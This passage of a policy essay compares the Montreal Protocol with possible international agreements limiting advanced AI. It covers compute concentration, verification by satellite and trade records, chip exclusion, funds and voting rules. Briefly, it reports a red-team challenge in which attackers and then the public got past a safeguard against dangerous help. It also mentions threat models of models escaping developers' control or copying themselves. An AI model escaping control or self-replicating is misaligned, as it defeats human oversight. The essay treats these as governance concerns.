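The lesson about thresholds fits the history badly, because the Protocol never set a level of ozone loss that would trigger action. It limited the tonnage of chemicals, which factories and customs offices could count. The nearest equivalent in AI is a limit on chips or training computation, rather than on what a model can do. The essay concedes that capability benchmarks are hard to set while the technology is changing so quickly.

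Speed is also Finke's main objection to the analogy. Grey and Segerie add that AI involves a wider range of actors and more immediate competition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects similar objections to borrowing from nuclear treaties, including the large role of private companies. A reader of the climate essay thought such parallels mainly showed how hard the problem was, and doubted they gave AI researchers much to act on.

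The pace of AI development is a good reason not to copy the Protocol's timetable, since almost eleven years passed between the Vienna Convention and the end of CFC production in rich countries. It is a weaker reason to reject the Protocol's mechanisms, because some of them could work on a shorter schedule.

### A more concentrated industry

To mark the treaty's anniversary in 2024, Tom Dlal wrote on the same forum that the treaty was one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A reader replied that ozone was a misleading guide to AI because it had been an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and simple substitutes. Another reader answered that a handful of companies, all in one country, made the leading AI models.

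The second reply is right about concentration. According to the Stimson Center, by one count only 15 companies made ozone-depleting substances when concern about the ozone hole began, and the United States made and used about a third of the world's CFCs. AI hardware is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Further up the supply chain, Gizmodo reports that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. CFC production never depended on one supplier, and China and India could make their own CFCs.

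Concentration makes an agreement easier to police, but it also means that one country has most of the business to lose. Concentration is also greater in hardware than in finished models. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy the file, whereas somebody had to manufacture every tonne of CFC.

### The missing substitute

A CFC substitute cools a refrigerator without sending chlorine into the stratosphere, but the ability that makes an AI system useful is often the one that makes it dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them.

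*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to move the most advanced AI research into one international body, cites the switch from CFCs to "safer" HFCs as a precedent. This is a poor example because HFCs warm the climate, and countries later amended the Montreal Protocol to limit them. It also doesn't match the proposal, which would change who builds advanced AI without providing a safer substitute.

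A better candidate for a substitute is an equally capable model with reliable protections. Finke describes a 2025 test of a system meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking it. Many got some harmful answers, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Even perfect protection of this kind would deal only with misuse, not with a model that escapes its developers' control.

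The prospect of controls revived research into CFC substitutes, and a limit on AI might encourage safety research in the same way, provided developers knew they could continue once they had made their systems safe. But chemists could estimate a new refrigerant's effect on ozone before anyone sold it, whereas researchers have no agreed test for whether a very capable AI is safe. A company would therefore not know what result would satisfy the regulators.

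### Measuring the harm and agreeing on it

Grey and Segerie list a clear scientific consensus among the conditions for the Protocol's success. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole, but they could already measure it. AI researchers disagree about the probability of human extinction caused by AI, which has never happened. In a 2023 survey, their average estimate of the chance that it happens within a century was 14.4 per cent. Grey and Segerie also collect individual estimates, including less than 0.01 per cent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and 99.9 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

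Past harm is a poor guide to this risk. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, but a year without incidents would not show that the next, stronger model was safe. Predictions of progress have also been unreliable. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 per cent.

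In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect rapid progress only after a crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety. They want governments to prepare treaty texts and agree which risks are unacceptable beforehand. The discovery of the ozone hole helped negotiators in a similar way, before the damage had become irreversible. A financial crash caused by AI might do the same. But governments worried about losing control of AI altogether cannot safely wait for a first disaster, because they might not recover from it.

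### Acting alone, and military value

By EPA's figures, it was worthwhile for the United States to cut CFCs even if no other country did, mostly because this delayed the damage. A unilateral pause in AI would bring a much shorter delay. Finke estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If the United States stopped and China continued at its usual pace, the world would reach each new level of capability roughly seven months later than it otherwise would, and the United States would lose its lead.

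Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. This is reasonable for harms that American models cause to Americans, but domestic regulation does not address a dangerous model built abroad, which is the main reason to want a treaty.

Military value also makes restraint harder. Advanced AI might give one country power over another, which CFCs did not, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that both governments see it as a way to gain an advantage their rival could not match. A government might break an AI limit in the hope of winning a war, which is a stronger incentive than the money foam makers saved by using illegal CFC-11. In this respect AI is closer to weapons, and weapons treaties can have wide membership and still suffer serious cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, yet Finke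 notes that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted a violation, and that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking it.

The military obstacle, however, depends on what leaders believe. Each side has a strong reason to continue the race if its leaders expect the winner to control its AI, but both would gain from stopping together if they expect even the winner to lose control. In 2023, leading figures in AI from both countries signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That is encouraging, but the signatures do not commit either government.

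### What can be seen from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips and draws 170 megawatts. Trade records also help detect smuggling, as they do with CFCs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

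These methods have limits. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Satellites cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside or rely on devices attached to the chips. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept checks that expose its models and training methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions transparency and confidence-building measures as alternatives where formal verification is impossible, but a government relying on them would have to trust its rival much more than it would with verification.

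Breaches of an AI agreement would also have to be detected sooner. Scientists reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions more than five years after it began, but exposing it still prevented further production. If inspectors discovered a forbidden training run only after it had finished, the model would already exist, possibly in many copies.

### When one failure is enough

Ozone loss depends on total emissions, so if countries outside the treaty account for 5 per cent of emissions, the members can still prevent about 95 per cent of the damage. With AI, one uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. How much this difference matters depends on whether developers would fail independently.

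Suppose ten developers each build a system that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

- If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. An agreement that stops nine of the developers reduces it to 2 per cent, which removes almost nine-tenths of the risk.
- If all ten use the same method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance is 2 per cent whether ten developers go ahead or only one. Stopping nine of them may gain time, but nothing else.

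Only the first case resembles ozone. Misuse is probably closer to the first case, because each additional company gives criminals another chance to find a badly protected model. Loss of control may be closer to the second, because the leading developers use similar methods.

An AI agreement could therefore leave out many more countries than the Protocol could, as long as it included every country able to build a dangerous system. More countries would gain that ability as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a country with a hundredth of the necessary computing power would have enough in a little over four years without buying more chips.

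### Exclusion from chips, models and markets

Losing access to foreign chips would hurt almost any country. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The council uses this figure to argue against exports, but it also shows how much a treaty could offer China for joining.

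Exclusion also gives a country a reason to build its own industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers still prefer Western chips, partly because the software for domestic chips is unstable and badly documented. But they can train on domestic chips at extra cost. A trade ban would therefore put less pressure on China than on most countries, as it did with CFCs.

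A weak chip industry may also be enough to break a strict limit. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. If each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site could reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about three and a half hours, and a hundred times the cap in two weeks. Chip controls can keep China behind competitors who are still advancing, but not behind members that have stopped at the cap. Exclusion can therefore penalise China for staying out, but it cannot contain the danger if China does so. It could both penalise a country with no chip industry and contain the danger from it.

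Withholding models would achieve less, because developers cannot recall models they have already published for download. Closing markets would not put much pressure on China either. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have relatively little foreign business to lose. A ban on goods made with forbidden AI would face the same problem as the ban on circuit boards washed in CFCs, because customs officers could not tell which model had helped write a piece of software.

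None of these penalties would work well against the United States, which has most of the chips and the largest AI companies. It would need other reasons to join, as it had in 1987.

### What ten extra years would mean

If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a given amount of computation would have about 59,000 times (3¹⁰) the effect after ten years. An agreement that let a country train without limits for that long would be pointless. Even a one-year delay in applying the limits would be longer than the gap between American and Chinese models.

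Few countries need such a delay. Most developing countries train no frontier models, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that many care more about access to data and computing power. They could comply with a halt to frontier training at once. They might need a year or two to register data centres and train inspectors, but allowing them that time would be a small concession.

The difficult case is a middle-sized power that hopes to build its own frontier AI industry. Extra time to comply would let it build that industry, which the agreement was meant to prevent. It would need some other reward, such as a guaranteed supply of computing power for permitted uses.

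### What a fund could pay for

An AI limit would have a much larger incremental cost than replacing CFCs did, and that cost would be harder to define. Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger alone at $6.4 billion, nearly 50% more than the Multilateral Fund had approved for all its projects by the end of 2025.

A fund would have to compensate a country for the benefits of models that nobody built, but not for its whole investment in a data centre, which could still run permitted models. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by a total of around 0.5 per cent over ten years. Finke assumes that governments expect a substantial and lasting rise in growth rates. Donors and recipients could not agree on a payment while their estimates differed so much.

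A lasting limit on AI would hurt some companies more than others. Jehn, who compares ozone with climate change, points out that CFCs were one product among many for their makers, whereas oil companies would have little left without oil. Google, like the chemical companies, has many other products, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI more as oil companies depend on oil, so their shareholders would have more reason to resist the limit.

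A fund could more easily pay for inspections, testing centres and secure equipment. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines strict inspections with technical help. Members could also contribute in kind by giving poorer countries computing time. Like the Multilateral Fund, an AI fund would need a cut-off date. The date would have to be early, because governments might otherwise build data centres partly to claim compensation for them.

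### Votes when two countries want a veto

The Protocol's original voting rule, which let the largest users block a change, would suit only the United States. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 72 per cent of the world's computing power and China has about 10 per cent. If an AI treaty required support from parties with half of that power, the United States could block any change on its own, but China could not.

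The 1990 rule, with its separate majorities in two groups, adapts better. Suppose one group contained only the United States and China, and the other contained everyone else. A majority of the first group would require both members, so each leading state would have a veto. The other countries could block a change if enough of them objected. That would be fairer than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives the other countries no vote.

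Either country could still weaken a fixed limit by vetoing every update, but the parties could avoid this by writing a falling limit into the treaty. A cap of 10²⁴ operations might drop to a third of that after one year and a ninth after two, unless the parties voted to change the schedule. A veto would then keep the limit falling. However, the threefold annual improvement behind this schedule is only an estimate, and if it proved wrong, either country could veto a correction.

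### Limits on training or narrower standards

Many of these difficulties belong to agreements that limit training. An agreement on safety standards, which might require testing, security checks and incident reports, would ask less of its members and look more like the ozone treaty:

| | Limit on training | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the leading states | Giving up more capable models | Some expense and delay |
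| Benefit of acting alone | A short delay if a rival continues | Fewer accidents and less misuse at home |
| Substitute | None that is reliably safe | A tested model in place of an untested one |
| Useful grace period | Only for paperwork and inspections | A year or two to set up testing |
| What a fund could cover | A small part of the lost benefits | Most of the extra cost in poorer countries |
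| What inspectors must establish | That nobody is training in secret | That known developers follow the rules |
| Effect of one capable outsider | Could defeat the purpose | Leaves much of the benefit intact |

Exclusion would also be more practical. A country could bar companies from selling an untested model in its market, much as parties to the Protocol refused refrigerators containing CFCs. A developer could regain access by having the model tested. Wilkinson and colleagues also think limited coordination is possible in narrow areas.

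Wilkinson and colleagues observe that most existing efforts deal with transparency, risk categories or voluntary restraint, and few would constrain the most capable systems. Companies already test their models, so a treaty could attract every country by requiring little more than testing, but its commitments would be shallow. Testing also protects people only if the tests can detect the danger.

Finke suggests a possible middle course: restricting particular abilities of AI systems, such as copying themselves without human help or carrying out advanced cyberattacks. Such limits would target the harm more directly than a cap on computation and leave other uses unrestricted. But he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to define these abilities in a way that developers could not evade, and governments would still disagree about which were too valuable to give up.
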